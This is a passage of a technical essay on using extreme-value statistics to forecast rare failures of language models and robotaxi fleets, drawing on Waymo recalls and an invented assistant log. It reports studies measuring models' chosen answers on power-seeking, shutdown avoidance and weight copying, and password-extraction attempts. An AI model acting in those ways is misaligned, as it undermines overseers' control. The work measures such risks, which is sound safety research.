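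| Test | Forecast of | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information | Worst query's probability | 47 times | 235 times |
| Hazardous information | Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Hazardous information | Aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned choices | Worst query's probability | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 11 times | 12,500 times |

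The worst-query forecasts for hazardous information were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least 2,500. Errors this large are possible because the probability of one exact answer can be tiny, and a small error in the score then becomes a huge error in the probability.

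Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. For a deployment of 50,000 queries, the average error was a factor of 157 with 100 evaluation queries and a factor of 23 with 1,000. The results for deployments of 90,000 queries look better than those for smaller deployments, but 100,000 queries allow only one such test per topic and model.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But even the true $Q(n)$ would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that none of $n$ independent queries exceeds it is $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37%. The Gumbel-tail forecasts therefore tend to be higher than $Q(n)$. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this bias to the shares assigned in the second step. On a logarithmic scale, the top evaluation query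 is on average rarer than its assigned share, which makes scores appear to rise too quickly as the number of queries grows.

The tests on misaligned choices used 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights or important information elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question under up to 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a business might give a model. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer. Worst-query forecasts were close, but many of these probabilities were high, which leaves little room for a large error. When no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the average error was a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the log-normal fit. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it does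 when it can act.

A smaller test sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The worst-query forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for using the highest probability in the evaluation set. When no evaluation query had a probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecast exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time. That figure covers only deployments with a query above 50%, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

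### Where the method assumes independent, identically distributed queries

To extend the line, the analyst assumes that queries are identically distributed. Jones and colleagues state that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so a query that is one in 100,000 during evaluation is equally rare afterwards. To treat $Q(n)$ as a forecast for the worst of $n$ queries, the analyst also assumes that the queries are independent. The product formula for aggregate risk further requires the answers to be independent given their probabilities. In the experiments, a model used the same instructions to write each query on a topic separately, so both assumptions about the queries held by design.

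A deployment log may violate the independence assumption even if nothing changes over time. Suppose 100,000 logged queries consist of 1,000 different ones, each sent 100 times. The worst query in the earlier example would then have about a 3% probability of causing a failure, instead of 26%, but sending it 100 times would still give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

Jones and colleagues did not test shifted query distributions. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make the evaluation set more realistic, but note that data from such a trial "does not handle temporal shifts". Attackers may adapt to the model, and users may find new uses for it as they learn what it can do. The team proposes repeating the forecast during deployment, which would bring in newer queries. This would resemble Åsljung's monitor for cars, but each forecast would still assume that future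 queries resemble recent ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum directly tested a shift between the evaluation and deployment sets. They told a model to keep a password secret and measured how likely it was to reveal the password under various attempts to extract it. When the evaluation set contained only the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment set contained the other kinds, the average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

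A forecast can also fail when the distribution stays the same but the evaluation set misses a rare kind of query. Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that produces the behaviour 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including one, but a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten. The line fitted to the other queries might still give a forecast of 26%. Measuring the sampled queries more precisely wouldn't help, because the rare kind isn't among them.

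This problem seems worse with real prompts than with generated ones. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and measured the probability that each answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. The study covers one narrow behaviour in one dataset, but it casts doubt on the cautious bias that Jones and colleagues found with generated queries.

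Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its risk scores follow the line more closely. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 60 and 14. They warn that training on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, since a model might lower it by moving a leak to later in its answer. They checked longer answers from their trained password models and found no leaks.

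### Estimating one query's risk with fewer samples

Repeated sampling requires many answers when the behaviour is rare. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million answers to estimate reliably. Such events still matter at scale, because at 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once per million messages would happen 2,500 times.

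Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample answers from this altered version, and correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ under the original model and $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one, the estimate from $k$ answers is

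$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model gives once in 50 attempts and the original once in 100,000 therefore counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful answer.

The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The team compared its estimates with 10,000 ordinary answers per query, which would contain only about one harmful answer at that probability. It also reported an estimate of five in a trillion for one query, which is far too small to check this way. An estimate will probably be too low if the altered model almost never gives a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives.

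Rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the probability that the model Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most dangerous rewording. An evaluation that tests only one wording per request can therefore miss most of the risk.

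The team also used these estimates to predict the highest probability of harm among $n$ new queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with a probability of harm at or below $\tau$, the usual formula for a block maximum gives a chance of $1 - F(\tau)^n$ that the highest exceeds $\tau$. They note that one step of the derivation requires independent queries and another requires identically distributed ones. They estimated $F$ from 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries, and this estimate predicted the risk in the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings, but doesn't show whether it can predict the risk of new requests.

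It also does not extrapolate, because it uses the observed shares without fitting a tail. With about 2,320 evaluation queries and 5,410 new ones, the estimated chance that some new query will exceed a threshold is 90% if exactly one evaluation query exceeded it, but zero if none did. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in the method of Jones and colleagues, which would add the extrapolation, but they did not test the combination.

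Other researchers have also worked on this step, estimating the risk of one query. Liu and colleagues pause answers partway through, use more computation on the ones that look likely to end badly, and weight the answers to keep the estimate unbiased. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly edits an answer and accepts or rejects each change. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) found that this editing method never reached events with a known probability below about one in 100,000. They instead retrain a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and tested this on two small models with events as rare as one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such direct estimates from the forecasting of Jones and colleagues. A direct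 estimate is more precise for a given query, but untested queries still require a forecast.

### What a log of single answers leaves out

A deployment log normally contains one answer per query. In the earlier example, the ten riskiest queries had elicitation probabilities between 0.4% and 3%. If each received one answer, there would be a 90% chance that none of the answers showed the behaviour. The analyst could not then tell from the log that these queries were riskier than the other 989, so there would be no scores to fit a line to.

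Angell and colleagues measured how much repeated sampling reveals. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models and compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
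| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models with the same result after one attempt differed by ten percentage points after 10,000.

An operator can recover some of the missing information by running logged queries through the model again. This requires the full conversation, the model version that answered it and, for an agent, a copy of the files and software it was using. Too few repeats can create a false tail. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 1% and were each run 100 times, three or four would probably show the behaviour at least five times, giving them an estimated probability of at least 5%. An operator who extended a line through the ten highest estimates would then predict even riskier queries that don't exist. The operator can reduce this error by running the queries with the highest estimates again and using only the new answers to estimate their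 probabilities.

### Scores for how bad an answer is

A log of single answers can support a block maxima analysis if each answer has its own severity score. An automatic classifier can supply these scores, but they can easily mislead, as in Zhou's study. He gave four open-weight models 30,000 prompts each and used the classifier Detoxify to score their answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. He then fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest 5% of scores. The fitted shape parameters were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails, even though no score can exceed 1.

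Zhou removed the upper limit by converting each score $s$ to $\log\{s/(1-s)\}$. With the highest 1% of the converted scores, the shapes were between −0.18 and 0, and the distribution fitted all four models. But the conversion can't correct the classifier's errors. For example, the classifier gave 0.9956 to a violent threat in a story, 0.9951 to a rant about a losing football club and 0.9978 to an account of passengers swearing. The account of swearing still ranks above the threat after the conversion, so the fitted tail describes strong language more than harm.

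A small sample also gave a false result in a pilot with 2,000 prompts. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter by 0.28, and the fitted distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models requires at least 1,570 values above the threshold from each model, or about 31,400 prompts per model if the threshold keeps the highest 5%. A difference between two models could also appear at one threshold and disappear at neighbouring ones.

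Researchers can instead grade answers by their consequences. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded factual errors from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, with small slips at the bottom and confident invention at the top. Wang collected answers to 10,000 questions from each of 21 models. He fitted an exponential tail to errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models only weakly, with a correlation of 0.44. They were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count for four models and too low for the other 17.

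Wang attributes the shortfall to the hard questions, which made errors more severe across the whole scale while the slope of the tail stayed similar. The test therefore changed the kind of question as well as extrapolating to worse errors. Of the mild errors, 71% were failures to recall a fact correctly, while fabrication was the most common type among severe errors, at 39%. Mild errors may therefore be an unreliable guide to fabrication.

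Other language models assigned most of the grades, and a manual check found that a third of the answers they graded 2 deserved a lower grade. The ranking of models by tail slope also depends on having a fine scale. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. Even nine levels are too few for the usual theory of extreme values, and he makes no claim about the tail beyond the top of the scale.

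For an agent that uses other software, the outcome that matters may be a yes or no, such as whether it deleted important data. Yang and colleagues point out that such an event has no natural score for how close the agent came to it, and that it is difficult to train a model to provide one from few examples. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) assigns a risk cost to every step of an agent's task and compares how often high costs occur under different safety methods. An analyst could treat each task as a block and the highest risk cost in it as the block maximum. But tasks vary in length, so the maxima would have the same problem as those from vehicle encounters of different lengths, and one bad decision can raise the risk cost of every later step.

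## A robotaxi fleet running one program: severe events that are not independent

Jones and colleagues could make their test queries independent by having a model write each one separately, but the operator of a robotaxi fleet can't do anything similar. All the cars run the same driving software, many use the same roads, and a storm reaches every car in a city at once. A fault in the software stays in every car until the operator installs a fix.

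Waymo's safety recalls give dates and counts for several such faults. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For a robotaxi, the recall is usually a software update.

### Faults that many cars share

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that makes a car move if it is blocking a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior, and the software began classifying cars as blocking the school bus they had stopped for.

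Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and its cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the opening record of an investigation, gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week, so the rate was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate applies only to the faulty release. By Waymo's account, a log ending in early August would not have contained the behaviour. A severity score based on time to collision (TTC) might have missed it even in October, because a car can pass a stopped bus illegally without coming close to anyone.

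Other events happened together because several cars met the same situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that drove into freeway work zones. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. If cars had entered work zones independently at the average rate of those 38 days, which had 13 entries, a day with seven entries would occur about once in 12 million days.

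A single truck can be the common cause of two collisions. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that another vehicle was towing at an angle, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*. Several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024). A single storm could also expose many cars to the same fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. As an interim response, Waymo updated its maps and restricted driving in bad weather.

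Some faults persist through many software releases. Waymo knew of 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and late 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers all software before the release of 7 November 2024. A fault can also seem to return after an update. Waymo updated its cars in June 2026 to recognise freeway work zones better, but Rivers counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Those three came days after an update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, as Wilkins notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

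| Fault | Vehicles recalled | Recorded events | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck | 444 | 2 collisions, minutes apart, December 2023 | Release of 20 December 2023 |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | 16 collisions, 2022 to late 2024 | On all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| School buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, September to November 2025 | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Freeway work zones | 3,871 | 13 entries on three dates, April and May 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
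| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, October and November 2026 | In development in late November 2026 |

These events involve two kinds of dependence, which affect a block maxima analysis differently. The seven entries on 18 May form a short-range cluster, since they happened close together in time and an entry months later need not be related to them. The school bus fault was a hidden state that every car shared while it ran that release.

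### What short-range clustering does to the maximum

Let $\tau$ be the expected number of values above a high level $z$ in a block of $n$ observations, so $\tau = n\{1 - F(z)\}$. If the observations are independent, the number above $z$ is approximately Poisson, so the chance that there are none is about $e^{-\tau}$, which is the GEV probability $G(z)$.

Now suppose that the same number of values exceed $z$ on average, but in clusters with a mean size of $1/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the extremal index. The expected number of clusters is then $\theta\tau$. If clusters far apart are nearly independent, the number of clusters is also roughly Poisson, so

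$$\Pr(M_n \le z) \approx e^{-\theta\tau} = G(z)^{\theta}.$$

As with merged blocks, the result is another GEV distribution with the same shape. The merging formula applies with $\theta$ in place of $m$, so at shape 0 the location changes by $\sigma\log\theta$ and the scale stays the same. If $\theta$ is $1/4$, the maximum over a day of clustered events behaves like the maximum over six hours of independent ones.

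As an example, consider an invented fleet whose daily maxima of negated TTC would have location −2.0 seconds, scale 0.4 seconds and shape 0 if its near misses were independent. The expected number of collisions would be $e^{-5}$, or one in 148 days, which is about 2.5 a year. Now let the near misses come in clusters of four, with the total number unchanged. The location becomes

$$-2.0 + 0.4\log\tfrac14 = -2.55 .$$

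The chance of at least one collision on a given day falls to 1 in 594, which is 0.6 such days a year. But a day with a collision now has four on average, so the fleet still has 2.5 collisions a year.

An analyst who fits a GEV to this fleet's daily maxima will get a location near −2.55 without having to know the events are clustered. Bücher and Zanger, like Bücher and Zhou, consider this an advantage of blocks over thresholds for estimating return levels.

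The advantage doesn't extend to the number of collisions. The fitted curve gives 0.6 a year, and an analyst who reported that as the collision rate would be too low by a factor of four. If $G_\theta$ is the fitted distribution, the expected number of collisions per block is

$$-\frac{\log G_\theta(0)}{\theta}.$$

The relevant figure depends on the decision. An operator who would take the whole fleet off the road after any collision needs the chance of at least one collision, while an insurer needs the expected number of collisions.

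Dividing by $\theta$ also assumes that collisions cluster as much as near misses do, which may not be true. In the autoregressive series that Bücher and Zanger simulated, neighbouring values are similar at ordinary levels, but the clusters break up at very high levels and $\theta$ is 1 in the limit. If a fleet's near misses came in fours but its collisions came singly, the correct figure would be the undivided 0.6 a year. Collisions would be more likely to cluster in a fleet where one car's crash leaves an obstacle for the next car.

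### Estimating the extremal index

The simplest way to estimate $\theta$ is to count clusters. The analyst picks a high threshold and a run length, and ends a cluster when no value has exceeded the threshold for the run length. The estimate is the number of clusters divided by the number of values above the threshold.

The work-zone entries can stand in for such values. With a run length of one or two days, 13 events in three clusters give $\theta = 3/13 = 0.23$, or 4.3 events per cluster. The events of 11 and 19 April both involved cars that passed closure signs in Phoenix. If the rule required eight days without an event to separate clusters, they would count as one cluster, and the estimate would fall to 2/13, or 0.15. The recall report also mentions "other events" without listing them. If there were ten of these, each on its own, $\theta$ would be 13/23, or 0.57. A recall report is a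 poor sample because a day with seven events is more likely to prompt a recall than seven separate days with one event each.

Ferro and Segers devised an alternative in 2003 that needs no run length. Measure the gaps between successive values above the threshold, and scale them so that their average is 1. If the threshold is high, a share $1-\theta$ of the gaps fall within clusters and are close to zero. The remaining share $\theta$ separate clusters and follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\theta$. The mean of the squared gaps is therefore $\theta \times 2/\theta^2 = 2/\theta$. Solving for $\theta$, with $N$ events and unscaled gaps $T_1, \dots, T_{N-1}$, gives the basic version of the estimator:

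$$\hat\theta = \frac{2\left(\sum T_i\right)^2}{(N-1)\sum T_i^2}.$$

Of the 12 gaps between the 13 work-zone entries, ten are within a single day and count as zero, and the other two are 8 and 29 days. The formula gives $2 \times 37^2 / (12 \times 905) = 0.25$, which is close to 0.23, but the agreement means little because only two gaps lie between clusters. Waymo also restricted freeway driving after the April events, so its cars had less opportunity to enter a work zone for some of those 29 days. A better calculation would measure the gaps in miles of freeway driving and repeat the estimate at several thresholds to see whether clusters get smaller as severity increases.

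Clusters also affect the choice of block size. Suppose a storm causes three hours of near misses. With hourly blocks, the storm produces three or four related maxima, and treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. With daily blocks, it produces one maximum unless it crosses midnight, which happens about one time in eight. Blocks several times longer than a typical cluster therefore remove most of this dependence between maxima.

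### A hidden state that lasts as long as the release

Longer blocks do not help in the same way when the cause is a fault in the software. Suppose each new release has a one-in-three chance of containing a fault that produces a severe event on 10% of days, and that releases without the fault produce none. Averaged over releases, a severe event happens on one day in 30. If days were independent, the chance of a 30-day month with no event would be

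$$(29/30)^{30} = 36\%.$$

But if one release runs all month, the chance is

$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \times 0.9^{30} = 68\%.$$

The expected number of days with an event is one per month in both cases, but in one case those days are concentrated in a third of the months, which average three each.

A clean month reduces the chance that the current release has the fault from 33% to 2%, but leaves the chance that the next release has it at 33%.

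The theory that extends block maxima to dependent series does not cover this case. Bücher and Zanger assume that dependence fades with time, and that it fades quickly enough for the chosen block size. If $\beta(r)$ measures how strongly observations at least $r$ steps apart still depend on one another, and the record contains $k$ blocks of size $r$, their conditions require

$$\sqrt{k}\,\beta(r) \to 0 .$$

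Blocks therefore can't be too short. The dependence caused by a storm is mostly gone after a day, but under a shared fault the first and last days of a release are as closely related as two neighbouring days, so $\beta(r)$ barely falls until the blocks are longer than the releases.

### 180 daily maxima, three versions

The effect on an interval is easiest to see when each version only raises or lowers the location. Suppose the maximum on day $t$ under version $v$ has location

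$$\mu_{vt} = \mu_0 + b_v,$$

where $b_v$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If $w$ is the standard deviation of daily maxima within a version, and $N$ days are spread equally over $V$ versions, the variance of the average maximum is

$$\frac{s^2}{V} + \frac{w^2}{N}.$$

Collecting more days under the same versions reduces only the second term.

A scale of 0.4 seconds and a shape of 0 give $w = 0.51$ seconds. If $s$ is 0.3 seconds and the fleet runs three versions over 180 days, an analyst who treats the days as independent calculates a standard error of 0.044 seconds. The correct standard error is 0.177 seconds, four times as large. The 180 maxima estimate the average as precisely as 11 independent ones would.

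Merging the days into weeks raises the standard error slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20. Every week under a version still shares the same $b_v$, so the first term stays at $s^2/3$. The second term grows because there are only about 26 weekly maxima, and at shape 0 they vary as much as daily ones.

The analyst also has to estimate $s$ from only three version averages, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 standard errors to 4.30. At shape 0, each 0.4-second change in location multiplies a small collision rate by $e$, or about 2.7, so the error can be expressed as a factor. The table treats the scale and shape as known, so real intervals would be even wider.

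| How the 180 days arose | 95% interval for a typical version | 95% interval for the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent days, no version effect assumed | within a factor of 1.2 | within a factor of 1.2 |
| Three versions of 60 days | within a factor of 7 | within a factor of 42 |
| Twenty versions of nine days | within a factor of 1.5 | within a factor of 5 |

With 20 versions, the analyst knows a typical version's collision rate fairly well, but the next version's rate remains very uncertain because that version will have its own unobserved $b_v$. An operator who wants to know whether a new release is safe needs the last column.

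### Resampling clusters and versions

An ordinary bootstrap draws single days from the log at random, with replacement, and refits the model to each new sample. This destroys the dependence, so the resulting intervals are as narrow as if the days really had been independent. For short-range clustering, the remedy is to resample longer stretches:

1. Divide the log into stretches that are several times longer than a typical cluster, such as weeks.
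2. Draw weeks with replacement until the new log is as long as the original.
3. Refit the model, including the estimate of $\theta$ if the target is the expected number of collisions.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the estimates.

To account for version effects, the analyst resamples whole versions with replacement, keeping all the days of each. This works badly with three versions, because there are only ten different combinations and one sample in nine contains only one version. The estimated spread is also too small on average, by about 18% when differences between versions dominate. With 20 versions, this bias is under 3%.

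A model with version-level random effects estimates $s$ directly. It has the same structure as the intersection models of Zheng and colleagues, with a term for each software version instead of each site. It can combine versions that ran for different lengths of time and can forecast an unseen version by drawing a new $b_v$. But it can't estimate $s$ precisely from only three versions. Even if each version's average were known exactly, the 95% interval for $s$ would run from half the estimate to more than six times it. In a Bayesian model, the prior for $s$ would therefore largely determine the forecast.

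Such a model is harder to trust partly because successive Waymo releases share most of their code. The gate and chain fault in the recalls affected software from 2022 until November 2024, so for this fault the releases in that period were not independent draws. Treating them as independent would again make the interval too narrow.

The other is that a fault may be absent from most releases and then appear all at once, as with the school buses. A normal distribution fitted to the small differences between ordinary releases would give such a jump a probability near zero. It is safer to count the releases that had a serious fault. If 20 independent releases have had none, the share of releases with one could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Driving each of those releases ten times as far would make it more certain that they had no serious faults, but it would not lower the 14%.

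Even with a correct list of releases, an analyst may not be able to separate the causes. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's school bus update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had reported the update complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders can't compare the rates before and after the update.

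At least one of the later incidents began with a human error. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. A remote assistant in Michigan, prompted by the car to say whether this was a school bus with active signals, answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. If the operator trains its remote assistants badly or gives them a poor view of the scene, that is also a hidden state shared by many cars, and it can persist through several software releases. An analyst can allow for it only if the log records when a car received remote advice, who gave it and what they could see.

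## An AI assistant that changes during the log: a worked example

Outsiders can't see the logs behind the robotaxi recalls, so they can't check what a block maxima analysis of them would have predicted. With an invented log, we know the true risk for every day and can compare it with the estimates that an analyst's choices produce.

Suppose a made-up AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day for 180 days. A grader scores each conversation by the natural logarithm of the damage it caused in dollars, counting anything below $1 as $1, so scores start at 0 and have no upper limit. The operator defines harm as a score of at least 10, or about $22,000 of damage. Through day 90, the share of conversations that score above $z$ is $e^{-z/0.5}$. On day 91, a new model version raises the scale, which is the 0.5 in the exponent, to 0.6. Conversations are independent of one another.

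With $n$ conversations a day and scale $\beta$, the daily risk is

$$R = 1 - \exp\left(-n\,e^{-10/\beta}\right) \approx n\,e^{-10/\beta}.$$

The daily maxima follow a GEV distribution with shape 0, scale $\beta$ and location $\beta\log n$ almost exactly, because exponential observations converge quickly.

| | Days 1–90 | Days 91–180 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Location of daily maxima | 5.76 | 6.91 |
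| Median daily maximum | 5.94 (about $380) | 7.13 (about $1,250) |
| Chance that a conversation causes harm | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 17 million |
| Daily risk | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Expected harmful conversations a year | 0.08 | 2.1 |

The worst conversation of a typical day becomes about three times as severe, but the risk of harm becomes 28 times as high. The whole log still has a 58% chance of containing no harmful conversations, so counting them would probably not reveal the change.

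### One average for two versions

The average daily risk over the 180 days is 0.003, which is about 15 times the risk under the old version and half the risk under the new one. The operator needs the current risk, so the average is too low.

Fitting one GEV distribution to all 180 daily maxima does not help. A GEV with the same mean, spread and skewness as the mixture has a shape of about −0.08 and gives a daily risk of 0.0026. The shape is negative because the data mix two groups of maxima with different centres. A negative shape implies an upper limit to the damage, although there is no such limit for either version of the assistant.

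If the analyst fixes the shape at 0, as Jones and colleagues did in their forecasts for language model queries, a fit to the mean and spread of the maxima gives 0.0056, which is nearly correct for the new version. The estimate is close only by luck, because the jump between versions widened the spread, which raised the estimate by about the right amount. If the new version had run for only the last 30 days, the same fit would have given 0.0014, a quarter of the current risk.

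### An order of work

An analyst who had the log but not the true values could work in this order:

1. Define the harm, and choose a severity score that rises continuously towards it.
2. Split the log wherever the model, the filters or the grader changed.
3. Choose the blocks and record how many conversations each one contains.
4. Fit a GEV distribution to the maxima from each part of the log.
5. Refit with longer blocks and compare the result with what the merging formula implies.
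6. Predict the maxima of later days that played no part in the fit.
7. Report a range for the current version, and say what would make it expire.

The score chosen in the first step determines what the version change looks like. In plain dollars, the maxima would have a shape of 0.5 before day 91 and 0.6 afterwards. Taking logarithms gives both versions a shape of 0 and turns the change in shape into a change in scale, which is much easier to estimate. The analyst would not know in advance that both shapes are 0.

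### When a split is worth its cost

The analyst can date the split from the version number in the log, but some changes leave no such record, such as a supplier's unannounced update to a filter. *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates* (2020) deals with a similar problem in river levels using Pettitt's test, which compares the ranks of the values before and after every possible date. When the study found a change, it split the record there and looked for trends in each part. If we pair a day from each half of the invented log, the later day has the higher maximum in about nine out of ten pairs, so the test would find the jump easily, though it could miss a smaller one.

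Splitting the log makes the estimates less precise, because each part has fewer maxima. With 90 daily maxima and an estimated shape parameter, the 95% interval for the new version's daily risk runs from about one-sixth of the true value to six times it. Hydrologists have long argued over the same trade-off, because they have to decide whether old floods are still a guide to new ones.

*Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, a government report, states that UK estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all assume stationarity. It warns that the estimates may be biased if the assumption is wrong, which would raise doubts about the design of flood defences. But Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, argue that the extra uncertainty of a more complex model can defeat its purpose. They recommend keeping stationary models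 for practical design, with intervals that allow for persistence over time. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that long records contain many local trends that do not continue in one direction, so a rise over a few decades is weak evidence about the next few.

Sea levels at Delfzijl in the Netherlands offer some support for both stationary and non-stationary models. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) fitted a stationary model to 11 overlapping 30-year stretches of the record. The median estimate of the hundred-year level ranged from 412 to 490 centimetres, and the study tried non-stationary models because of this variation. But the 90% intervals were 146 to 285 centimetres wide, wider than the 78-centimetre range of the estimates. The non-stationary models also generally scored somewhat worse on criteria that penalise complexity.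 The study averaged the models instead of choosing one, and gave two of the non-stationary versions weights of roughly 20% to 30% each.

An analyst with a release date is better placed than most hydrologists, because both the cause of the change and the day it took effect are known. The analyst can fit a stationary model to the new version's data alone, without a theory of how risk evolves. Fitting a trend to the whole invented log would be a mistake. A straight line through the 180 maxima replaces the jump with a steady rise of 0.01 a day. Extended for another 90 days, the line puts the average daily maximum 1.2 points too high, which at a scale of 0.6 overstates the daily risk more than sevenfold.

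Splitting the log is not always justified, even when the release date is known. If the new version had raised the scale only from 0.5 to 0.51, the risk would have risen by 48%, and the pooled average would have been 16% too low for the new version. With the shape known to be 0, splitting would have widened the interval from a factor of 2.7 in each direction to a factor of 4, so pooling would have been the better choice.

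In this example, pooling the versions understates the risk by a factor of two, which is smaller than the uncertainty from fitting them separately. But the size of that error depends on how long each version ran, and the pooled fit's interval does not reflect it. A compromise is to give each version its own location and scale but a common shape, which narrows the new version's interval from a factor of 6.3 to a factor of 4.3. The intersection models share information between sites in a similar way. This approach is valid only if the new version did not change the shape.

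### More conversations at the same risk

Use of the assistant may also grow. Doubling the number of conversations raises the location of the daily maxima by $\beta\log 2$, which is 0.42 when the scale $\beta$ is 0.6. The daily risk doubles to about 0.012, but each conversation still has a 1 in 17 million chance of causing harm. An analyst who saw only the maxima might conclude that the assistant was getting worse.

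If the old version had stayed in place and use had grown tenfold, the location would still have risen from 5.76 to 6.91, as it did on day 91 when the version changed, but the daily risk would have risen tenfold, to 0.002, instead of 28-fold. Only the spread of the maxima distinguishes the two cases, since growth leaves the scale at 0.5.

The log records the number of conversations, so the analyst can correct for it. If day $t$ had $n_t$ conversations and $G_0$ is the distribution of the maximum on a day with $n_0$, then

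$$G_t(z) = G_0(z)^{\,n_t/n_0}.$$

This is the merging formula with $n_t/n_0$ in place of $m$, so at shape 0 the location changes by $\sigma\log(n_t/n_0)$. The correction adds no parameters, whereas the intersection models had to estimate the effect of traffic volume from the data.

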